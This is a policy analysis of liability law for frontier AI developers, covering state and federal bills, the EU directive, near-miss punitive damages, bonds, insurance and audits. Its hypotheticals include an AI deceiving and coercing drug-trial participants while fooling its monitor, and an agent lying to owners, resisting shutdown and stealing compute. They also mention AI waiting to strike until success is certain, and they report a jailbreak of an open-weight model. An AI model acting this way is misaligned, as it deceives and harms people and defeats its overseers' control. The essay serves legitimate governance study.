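A legislature can settle by statute whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, as a template for states. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Its findings cite the high risk, the limits of reasonable care and the small number of companies that profit. They omit the activity's location and its value to the community, the two factors least helpful to the case for that declaration.

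A company must meet two conditions to count as a frontier developer. First, it must have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a number the template leaves in brackets for each state to adjust. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take about four months to do that many. Second, the company must control a model that can work across at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing a catastrophe.

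The computing threshold applies to the company, not to the model that causes the harm. A developer that had once passed 10²⁶ would be liable for a much smaller model if that model were capable enough. The Future of Life Institute's own summary in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to the model. That rule would leave a gap as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

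Strict liability would begin only when the harm reached one of four thresholds:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose disruption would severely affect the state's security, economy, health or safety;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property within 12 months.

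The bill adds up the deaths and injuries caused by all of a developer's models over any 12 months, so a hundred separate deaths connected with a chatbot could meet the threshold without what people would normally call a catastrophe. This would be difficult to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to show causation in all hundred cases. If they could prove only 99, ordinary law would apply.

If several frontier developers worked on the model that caused the harm (for example, one trained it and another added capabilities), the bill makes them jointly and severally liable. A developer that paid the victims could then recover a share from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. Developers whose contributions were too remote would owe nothing.

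A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, would be strictly liable for five years. The liability would extend to models that others derived from the published one, but only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm. This clause refers to "high-capability" models, a term the bill never defines, though it presumably means frontier models.

Businesses that use a frontier model or build products on it would be exempt, as would cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, unless a frontier developer controlled them. The exemption covers only the new liability, so a power company that carelessly gave an AI agent control of its network could still be sued for negligence. The frontier developer could not require the power company by contract to cover the developer's ARCH Act liability, because the bill voids such agreements.

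The bill would close several gaps in product liability. It applies to development as well as release, so it would cover a disaster caused by a model during internal testing. It also rules out the defense that the model acted on its own. It is less clear whether victims could recover purely financial losses. Disruption of infrastructure counts as catastrophic harm regardless of its cost, which suggests that a port could claim for a lost week of business, but the bill doesn't list the losses that victims can recover. The bill also doesn't require developers to be able to pay damages.

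### Other bills and the European directive

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). He was defending existing law, which mostly requires fault, though his words could also describe strict liability. Several legislators want to go further than existing law.

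Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable even if they took reasonable care, so a victim would need to prove that the agent caused the harm but not that its developer was at fault.

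Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would keep a fault requirement. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which requires proof of intent. Intent is hard to attribute to an agent. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley instead described the developer's test as "reckless" design. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known danger, which is much harder to prove than a missing safeguard.

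The hacking law already allows victims to recover revenue lost when an attack interrupts a service, so a port might be able to claim losses that negligence law would not cover. But it also bars civil suits over negligently designed software. Unless the bill overrides that bar, developers could use it to defeat many of the claims the bill is meant to allow.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products and give providers a duty to ensure that using one "does not cause injury to a user", according to Giella (2026), *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. Providers could be liable despite taking all reasonable care. The bill covers general-purpose and customer-service chatbots, and applies to both developers and distributors. It has no catastrophe threshold, but providers owe the duty to users, so it might not protect a stranger harmed by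 an AI agent. It passed its first committee in October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and was still before the Appropriations Committee in mid-November. A New York bill, by contrast, would make developers of large models strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the models, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product even when a company supplies it through the cloud, a question that American courts have left open. Open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

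Under the directive, a victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, although lawyers often describe the regime as strict liability. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive makes the proof easier. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where a product is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

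| Measure | What a victim must still prove | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model state bill) | A frontier developer's model caused the harm, and the total passed a catastrophe threshold | Smaller accidents |
| CLAIM Act (federal draft) | The developer's agent caused the harm | Harm from AI that is not an agent |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (federal) | An agent's hacking caused the loss, and the developer knew or should have known of the ability and lacked reasonable safeguards | Harm other than hacking |
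| A5607 (New Jersey) | Using the chatbot injured the user | Probably strangers |
| EU directive | A defect, the damage and a causal link, with presumptions in hard cases | Companies' own losses |

### A $1.2 billion accident

Suppose an energy company uses an agent, built on a frontier model, to manage customers' heating. During a cold spell, the agent switches off the heating in thousands of buildings to save electricity. Pipes freeze and burst, causing $1.2 billion of property damage, $300 million of it to homes and $900 million to shops, offices and warehouses. The developer had tested the model thoroughly and taken every precaution a court would consider reasonable.

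Under negligence law, the developer owes nothing. The owners may have a claim against the energy company if it was careless in giving the agent so much control. Otherwise, the owners and their property insurers bear the whole $1.2 billion loss.

Under the ARCH Act, the developer owes all $1.2 billion however careful it was, because the property damage exceeds $1 billion. The owners must prove that the model caused the damage and that it exceeds the threshold. If $250 million of the $1.2 billion were lost business, the property damage would be only $950 million, and the developer would owe nothing under the Act unless the accident counted as a significant disruption of infrastructure.

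Under the EU directive, a court would ask whether the model was defective. Heating that shuts down in freezing weather looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court might presume a defect, and the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful. Only individuals can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for work, so the developer would owe at most the $300 million of damage to homes. Businesses would have to rely on national law, which usually requires fault. The developer could still avoid liability under the directive by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defense. It would have a fair chance of proving this if the behavior was new.

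The same accident could cost a careful developer nothing, $300 million or $1.2 billion, depending on which law applies. Victims would recover the most under the ARCH Act in this example, but that result depends heavily on an arbitrary threshold. If the accident had caused $900 million of damage, all of it to homes, European homeowners could have recovered the full amount, while American homeowners would have recovered nothing under the ARCH Act.

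### Objections and replies

Kahn warned that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer that publishes its weights can't monitor what people do with them or withdraw them later, and it earns little or nothing from most of their uses. Under the ARCH Act it would still be liable for five years. Many companies would probably stop publishing weights, and researchers and small businesses would lose models they can study and adapt. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models improve defenses and transparency.

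Supporters can reply that irreversible releases should face a stricter rule, because a developer that discovers a danger afterwards can do little about it. 葉 also reports that the British security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The ARCH Act would not cover most open-source developers, since few have the computing power to reach its threshold.

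Still, this is a serious objection. Open-weight developers capture even less of the benefit of their models than other developers, so full liability is more likely to stop a release that would have done more good than harm. Liability might not remove the danger either. The Act would apply to any model that people could access from the state, but an American victim would struggle to collect a judgment from a Chinese company with no assets in the United States. If American companies stopped publishing and Chinese companies continued, users would switch to the Chinese models. At the hearing Roll Call covered, Republican senators raised the broader worry that new rules would cause the country to fall behind China.

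Kahn also worries that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. If a developer must pay for whatever goes wrong in a customer's product, it may prefer to make the product itself. Suppose a customer's software for power plants creates $4 million a year of expected liability for the developer, and monitoring that costs $500,000 would reduce this to $1 million. The developer can charge the customer $4 million more, refuse to sell unless the customer installs the monitoring, or launch a rival product and do the monitoring itself. Only the last option drives the customer out of the market, and it makes sense mainly if the developer can't check that the customer's monitoring works.

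The ARCH Act makes the problem somewhat worse by forbidding developers to shift their liability to customers by contract. The ban protects small firms from taking on more liability than they could pay, but it also prevents a large utility that understands its own network from agreeing to bear the risk. Allowing such agreements with customers that prove they can pay would ease the problem without hurting small firms.

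The objection that seems fairest is that developers should not pay for other people's crimes. Under a federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Similarly, nobody expects a carmaker to compensate a bank when robbers escape in one of its cars.

Courts have sometimes held companies liable for very dangerous activities even when criminals caused the harm. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew it up, apparently to hide an earlier theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the site were strictly liable because such a crime was one of the dangers of storing explosives. A practical argument for holding AI developers liable for criminal misuse is that criminals can rarely pay for the harm from a large attack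 and aren't deterred by the threat of damages, while the developer may be able to make the attack harder. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) told senators that existing law will not do enough to deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI.

The explosives did all the damage in Anchorage, whereas a model may add little to what a criminal could already do. Even under strict liability, victims must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the model. Suppose a model raised an attack's chance of success from 10 to 15 percent. If the attack succeeds, the probability that it would have failed without the model is 5 in 15, or one third. That is below the usual standard of more likely than not, so the victims would recover nothing from the developer, even though its model had raised the chance of success by half. If the model had instead raised the chance from 5 to 15 percent, the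 probability would be two thirds and the developer would owe the full loss.

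## Extra damages for accidents that could have been catastrophes

Strict liability would let more victims win in court, but it would not help a bankrupt developer pay them, and after the worst disasters there might be no courts left. The economist Robin Hanson and the law professor Gabriel Weil have each proposed collecting damages earlier. When an AI system does limited damage in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the company responsible would pay for that damage and for the larger risk it took.

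Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and deceives the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A more patient system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do far more damage, and the people who deployed this one could not have been sure that the harm would be this limited. Ordinary damages would cover only the $10 million.

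### Hanson's formula

Hanson's *Foom Liability* concerns an AI system that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it, a scenario known as "foom". Hanson is less worried about this than some people, but he wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. So many things must go wrong for foom to end in disaster that he expects many more incidents in which only some of them do. He would make liability for these incidents strict, require insurance, and set the damages *D* at

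*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ.

*H* is the harm to the victims. Policymakers would choose *M*, a fixed sum above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above one. *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
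- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

Suppose the drug trial met four of these conditions: the system was an agent, it had a wide range of tasks, it deceived people, and its owner monitored it negligently. If *M* is $5 million and *F* is 2, the company owes ($5 million + $10 million) × 2⁴, or $240 million. It would owe $60 million if the trial met two conditions and $3.84 billion if it met all eight.

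*M* increases the damages for alarming incidents that do little harm. Suppose a general-purpose agent lies to its owners, resists being shut down and steals $50,000 worth of computing time. This incident meets five conditions, so the damages would be about $162 million, compared with $1.6 million without *M*.

The formula works less well for large but mundane accidents. In the earlier burst-pipe example, an agent caused $1.2 billion of damage by turning off the heating. If acting as an agent was the only contributing condition, the developer would owe $2.41 billion. The extra $1.21 billion is more than seven times the bill for the agent that tried to escape, although the heating failure gave much less reason to fear a catastrophe.

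Weil told Filan that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would limit their discretion much, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. If a jury decided that the drug trial system's values had also changed "greatly", the company would owe another $240 million. Weil also sees no good reason to weight all eight conditions equally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in AI doom, was more favorable and thought the scheme might help if governments enforced it worldwide.

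### Weil's version

Weil would have the jury estimate the risk of a catastrophe and award punitive damages for it. If the jury found that deploying the drug trial system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that would be $20 million each in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 each in compensation.

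The 0.2 percent would come partly from tests of the model. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* suggests that experts list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the probability that the system was capable of it, and the probability that a capable system would do it. If these were 4 percent and 5 percent, the combined probability would be 0.2 percent. Adding up the expected harm from each route gives a minimum for the total, since the experts may have missed some routes.

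The jury would estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have when the company trained or deployed the system, based on what the company knew or should have known. The accident itself suggests that the system was more dangerous than its makers believed, but it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because the company will probably withdraw the system. Weil would use the accident mainly as evidence of what the company should have realized beforehand.

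Punitive damages would account only for harms too large for anyone to pay. Weil told Filan that the largest insurance policies are currently about $10 billion, and that he would start with a low threshold for these damages. A company that could show it had $100 billion of coverage would face punitive damages only for risks above that amount.

A system may cause several accidents, and they do not all reveal the same danger. Weil therefore gives each plaintiff a share *S* of the punitive damages:

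*S* = *U* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

*U* is the expected harm that nobody could pay for. (Weil calls it *N*, which has a different meaning in Hanson's formula.) *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and *C*ₜ is the expected total for everyone the system injures. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percent, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

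Suppose the drug trial system also overcharged hospitals by $10 million because of a billing error. Precautions against deception have an *E* of 0.8 and precautions against billing errors have an *E* of 0.2, so the average is 0.5. The trial participants would share $1.6 billion of the punitive damages, and the hospitals would share $400 million. Without the last fraction, each group would receive $1 billion, and the company would have as much reason to fix its billing as to stop the deception, even though better billing would do much less to prevent a catastrophe.

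Weil suggests a shortcut for *C*ₜ that would make the damages too low. The formula requires the harm that the company should have expected, but he would let courts add up the harm the system actually did. Suppose equally dangerous systems each create $2 billion of expected harm, but only one in ten ever causes a small accident. Only one company in ten would then pay the $2 billion, so the average charge would be $200 million. To make companies bear the full risk, the award after the drug trial would have to be $20 billion.

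### Changes to the law

The drug trial participants would probably receive no punitive damages today, because a company that believed its system was safe was neither malicious nor reckless. Weil would also allow punitive damages in ordinary negligence and strict liability cases.

The rules on damages for deaths would also need to change. Weil pointed out to Filan that courts applying them literally would value a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since it would leave no survivors with losses. He doesn't expect a court to do this, but he wants legislatures to bring damages closer to the figure regulators use, about $10 million a life. At that figure, damages for a million deaths would be $10 trillion.

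State courts could drop the malice requirement, but Weil doesn't expect them to. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, argued long ago that punitive damages should depend on how likely a defendant is to escape liability, but courts did not adopt the idea. Legislatures are a better prospect, although most of their tort reforms have made suing harder. A legislature could limit the rule to AI and enact it before the first accident, whereas courts have to wait for a case.

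### Constitutional limits

A statute could not override the Constitution's due process limits on punitive damages. The rough ceiling of ten to one comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), which rejected a $145 million punitive award against an insurer that had done $1 million of harm. Weil's award in the drug trial case would have an even higher ratio, 200 to 1. The Utah court had defended the $145 million partly on the ground that the insurer would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. The justices thought this argument had little to do with the harm in the case, and Polinsky and Shavell's theory rests on the same kind of reasoning.

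The U.S. Supreme Court allows judges to compare a punitive award with the potential harm as well as the actual harm. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages against a company whose bad-faith claim to oil and gas rights had done $19,000 of damage. The justices later described the ratio of award to harm as 10 to 1, because they counted the much larger loss the scheme could have caused. Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct* quotes the case's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, which closely resembles a near miss. According to *State Farm at Three*, several lower courts have since used "dubious notions" of potential harm to preserve large awards.

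But *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) makes this argument hard for Weil to use. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked jurors to think of the other smokers in Oregon. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and that potential harm means harm the plaintiff might have suffered. Almost all the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe would be outside the case. If a $1 trillion loss fell evenly on 340 million Americans, each trial participant's share would be about $2,900, far less than the $100,000 they had already lost. Juries may consider danger to the public when deciding how blameworthy the defendant was, but that is unlikely to justify punitive damages of 200 times the compensation.

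Weil replies that a statute would give companies fair warning, which is one of the Court's concerns. A legislature could also set heavy civil penalties for endangering the public, since courts compare punitive awards with the penalties for similar conduct. But neither step gets around the *Williams* rule, so courts would probably strike down Weil's award if it were paid to private plaintiffs.

A penalty collected by the state on the public's behalf would have a better chance of being upheld, although it might have to satisfy the Constitution's separate ban on excessive fines. It would also avoid the risk that paying $20 million to someone with a $100,000 injury could tempt people to get hurt. In a note added in June 2024, Hanson proposed that much of the money go to a more diffuse recipient than the victims, and Weil has also suggested that plaintiffs need not receive all of it.

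### Can juries estimate the risk?

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and vary widely. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and another at 0.02 percent, the award could be $2 billion or $200 million.

Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and must do so before anyone has seen the system fail. This is only partly convincing, because a regulator can often manage with a much rougher estimate. For example, a $2 million safeguard that would halve the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe is worth $1 billion if the risk is 0.2 percent and $100 million if it is 0.02 percent, so a regulator should require it either way. A jury setting damages would have to choose between the two estimates or find one of its own.

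Weil also argues that juries' mistakes would matter little if juries were as likely to guess too high as too low, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. That argument holds for a company that can pay any award. But suppose juries would award $200 million half the time and $3.8 billion the other half, an average of $2 billion. A developer worth only $1 billion would pay either $200 million or its full $1 billion, an average of $600 million. Juries might also err more often in one direction, for instance by overestimating the danger after hearing from injured people.

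Trout objects more broadly that punitive damages would send developers a "very oblique and noisy signal" about which risks to reduce. Developers might conclude that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. If $50 million of legal work could cut a $2 billion award by a quarter, it would save $500 million, and few safety projects can reliably return that much. Weil answers that companies respond to the prospect of liability long before a trial, and that compulsory insurance would make them pay premiums for that risk right away.

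Trout is probably right that the effect would be weaker than Weil's formula implies. But imprecise damages can still make carelessness more expensive if juries can at least roughly tell large risks from small ones. Insurers and the government indemnity program that Trout prefers would need the same estimates as juries.

### Missing warnings

Under either proposal, a company pays only if someone is hurt and can prove it. A company that discovered its system had deceived trial participants might therefore keep quiet. If that halved the chance of a lawsuit, it would cut the company's expected damages from $2 billion to $1 billion, and it might cost less than making the system safer. Hanson's answer is that companies can't know which near misses will become known, so they will try to prevent all of them. But they would still try less hard than if every near miss became known. Penalties for concealment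 and rewards for employees who report it would largely solve this problem.

Companies could eliminate the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, and this would be harder to stop. Weil's formula provides some protection, because if the company fixed only its billing errors, most of the $2 billion charge would remain and go to the trial participants. But if it also trained the system never to deceive participants in a drug trial, there would be no plaintiffs and the company would owe nothing, even if the system would still deceive people when it had more to gain. Weil accepts that this could happen.

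The proposals also depend on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable loss. At the current insurance limit of about $10 billion, they could cover $10 trillion. With only ten near misses, they could cover $100 billion, less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

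Hanson expects near misses to be common because a takeover would require so many steps. Many of the people most afraid of AI expect few near misses, because they think a sufficiently capable system would wait until it was almost certain to succeed. Agents have already done limited damage that could have been worse, but nobody can calculate the ratio of near misses to catastrophes because there have been no catastrophes. Weil concedes that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may have to approve models before release.

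## Bonds, compulsory insurance and shared liability

Near-miss damages come due only after an accident, while financial security rules require a developer to show, before it trains or releases a model, that there will be money to pay for harm. The economist Boyd, who reviewed such rules in American environmental law, considers them an important complement to liability. They make it more likely that victims get paid, but they don't settle who owes what.

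### Five forms of security

Suppose a developer must secure $10 billion, and its model then does $6 billion of damage for which it is liable.

| Form of security | Before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Posted bond | The developer deposits $10 billion in escrow and receives the interest | The escrow agent pays victims $6 billion of the developer's money |
| Minimum capital | The developer keeps assets worth at least $10 billion more than its debts | The developer pays victims from its general funds, if it still can |
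| Compulsory liability insurance | The developer pays a yearly premium | The insurer pays victims, apart from any share the policy leaves to the developer |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors deposit $10 billion, and the developer pays them a yearly return | The fund pays victims, and investors lose $6 billion |
| Industry pool | Nobody pays anything | The developer pays what it can, and other frontier developers pay the rest |

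Minimum capital is the weakest guarantee because the developer keeps the money and can lose it. Suppose a developer has $30 billion of assets and $20 billion of debts, which satisfies the capital rule. It then causes an accident and owes the victims $6 billion. Customers leave, and its assets fall to $15 billion against total debts of $26 billion. If all creditors rank equally, each gets about 58 cents on the dollar, and the victims receive $3.5 billion. A bond for the full $6 billion would have covered their whole claim, because other creditors could not claim the deposit.

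A developer can pay a surety company to guarantee its bond instead of posting cash. *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) puts the fee at usually 1 to 5 percent of the bond amount. A surety that has to pay can normally recover the money from the developer, whereas an insurer bears the loss itself. This difference affects safety because insurance and catastrophe bonds, which protect a company from ruin, can also make it careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. The price of the cover then has to give the company a new reason to be careful.

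### Refundable assurance bonds

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed an especially demanding bond. A company whose activity might damage the environment would deposit an amount equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it could do. It would get the money back, with some of the interest, only by proving that the damage had not happened and would not happen. Otherwise the deposit would pay for repairs and compensation.

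An assurance bond moves the burden of proof to the company by making doubt cost it money. Normally the company benefits from doubt, because the public must show that an activity is dangerous before restricting it. Costanza and Cornwell proposed refunding the bond in stages as evidence arrived, with a court-like body to settle disputes. They designed it for cases where the probability of harm is unknown, such as a newly synthesized chemical, rather than for risks insurers can measure, such as car accidents. The legal scholar Kysar later recommended assurance bonds for nanotechnology because its risks and benefits were both very uncertain.

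Suppose a frontier developer posts a $10 billion bond that earns 4 percent interest, while the same money would earn 10 percent in its business. The bond costs the developer $600 million a year in forgone earnings. If it could get $2 billion back by producing good evidence that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, it would save $120 million a year and have reason to pay for the research. Under negligence law, plaintiffs might use the same research as their strongest evidence against the developer.

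Costanza and Cornwell expected the two rates of return to differ little on average, which is doubtful for a company growing as fast as a frontier developer. The size of the bond is a larger problem. If the worst plausible damage is another pandemic costing $16 trillion, no developer could post the money, and a surety's fee of 1 percent would be $160 billion. A bond that developers can afford would cover only much smaller accidents. Costanza and Cornwell warned that some mining companies had found it cheaper to forfeit a low bond than to restore the land.

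A cash bond costs the developer $600 million a year whether the chance of disaster is one in a hundred or one in a million. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by supporters of bonds, that anyone who believes a risk is small should have no trouble guaranteeing against it. A surety that accepted the one-in-a-million figure would expect to lose only $10,000 a year on a $10 billion guarantee and might charge little, but few sureties would accept that figure on the developer's word.

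It is also unclear what would count as proof that a model is safe. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can eventually retire it, which ends most of the risk, but one that has published the weights can never show that nobody will misuse them. Under a strict reading, that developer would never get its bond back.

### What a coverage minimum changes

Compulsory insurance would cost much less up front. Suppose a small frontier developer is worth $2 billion. Each year, its model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion accident and a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The developer is strictly liable, and the law requires it to buy $10 billion of cover. For simplicity, the premium equals the insurer's expected payout of $110 million a year. The developer can take either of two precautions, each costing $30 million a year.

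| Yearly saving from the precaution | For society | For the owners, if uninsured | In the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the chance of the $10 billion accident | $50 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Halving the chance of the $2 trillion disaster | $1 billion | $1 million | $5 million |

The developer takes neither precaution if it is uninsured, because its owners can lose only $2 billion. Insurance leads it to take the first one, because the insurer would have to pay for the whole accident and sets the premium accordingly.

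It still leaves out the second, which is worth 20 times as much to society. The insurer would pay at most $10 billion of the $2 trillion, so the premium hardly reflects the disaster. The developer would need a $60 billion policy to break even, about six times the largest policies Weil knows of. This tail risk stays unpriced even if the insurer estimates every probability correctly.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) accepts this but thinks that many precautions reduce both kinds of risk. These include better security against model theft, stronger containment during testing, and closer monitoring of agents. In the example, a $30 million precaution that halved both probabilities would cut the premium by $55 million, so the developer would take it and society would also get the $1 billion benefit. Weil cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face,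 a company that hosts AI models, in which safeguards had been weakened and containment failed. Other precautions overlap less. For example, preventing a model from helping to design a virus would prevent few everyday claims.

The $10 billion minimum would have little effect on the incentives of a developer worth $1.5 trillion, because its owners already have far more than that at stake. For such a developer, the main benefit would be to reserve $10 billion for victims, who would not have to share it with suppliers and lenders.

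The example also assumes that the insurer takes the precautions into account when setting premiums. If it sets premiums by revenue alone, neither precaution saves the developer anything, and insurance could make the smaller accident more likely. An uninsured developer would spend $5 million to halve the chance of that accident, because doing so would save its owners $10 million, but it would not spend the money if it were insured at a flat premium.

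### Whether insurers would notice

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Insurers can inspect customers, charge careless ones more, require safety standards, or make customers bear part of each loss. They can help most where customers otherwise have little reason to be careful, which Trout thinks is true of catastrophes that mainly hurt strangers. He expects little from a broad mandate for small policies. He prefers a narrow mandate that requires large policies for catastrophes only, from one specialized insurer that covers all the major developers.

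Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, uses workers' compensation to provide some evidence that insurers can improve safety. After American law clearly assigned liability for workplace injuries to employers in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers were probably not responsible for the whole decline, because machinery was also improving.

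Insurance against hacking and data theft is a more recent and less encouraging case. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked and give discounts to companies that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) recounts how little of this happened. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers lacked data, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that could show whether a company encrypted its data but not whether it had done so properly. Most ended up basing premiums on revenue and industry, so better security did not lower their customers' premiums. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

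Insurers also found ways to reduce their payments without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that lawyers supplied by insurers after an attack sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because they feared plaintiffs would obtain the record. Insurers therefore lost evidence about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problem with AI and would rather have the government require incident reports, tests and audits.

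Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on certain requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also argues that crude premiums do some good, because a company that deploys more AI pays more and so has a reason to deploy less. In the example, such a premium might discourage the developer from running the model, but it would not lead the developer to run it more safely.

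The comparison with cyber insurance probably makes compulsory cover for frontier developers look worse than it would be. A cyber insurer with thousands of small customers can't examine each of them closely, but a $110 million premium from a single developer would pay for a team of specialists with access to its models. Lawyers may still conceal the evidence, and Trout agrees that only legislation can prevent this. He favors disclosure rules and liability without fault for catastrophes, since a company has less to gain from hiding its carelessness when victims don't need to prove it.

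### Insurers in place of auditors

Congress has been considering auditors instead. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with Trahan among its sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the bill, as BillTrack50 summarizes it, large frontier developers would have to publish a risk management plan and have independent auditors check every year that they followed it. For very large developers, government-licensed private organizations would also continually assess whether the plan dealt adequately with catastrophic risks. PolicyRisk puts the thresholds at $50 million for large developers and $5 billion in revenue for very large ones. An earlier draft required the licensed organizations to audit twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

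OpenAI supports independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Some proposals would also reward developers for passing an audit. Ball (2025) suggested in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers who volunteered for private certification should be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. A similar California bill failed this year. Connecticut has created a pilot program in which certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

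Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay the auditors. An auditor that finds serious faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Credit-rating agencies were in this position before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities chose which agency rated those securities. The government could revoke the licenses of lenient auditors, but identifying them would require much of the expertise it was trying to hire. The FRONTIER Act includes conflict-of-interest rules, according to PolicyRisk. Rules like these can prevent an auditor from owning a client's shares, for example, but the auditor will still want to keep the client.

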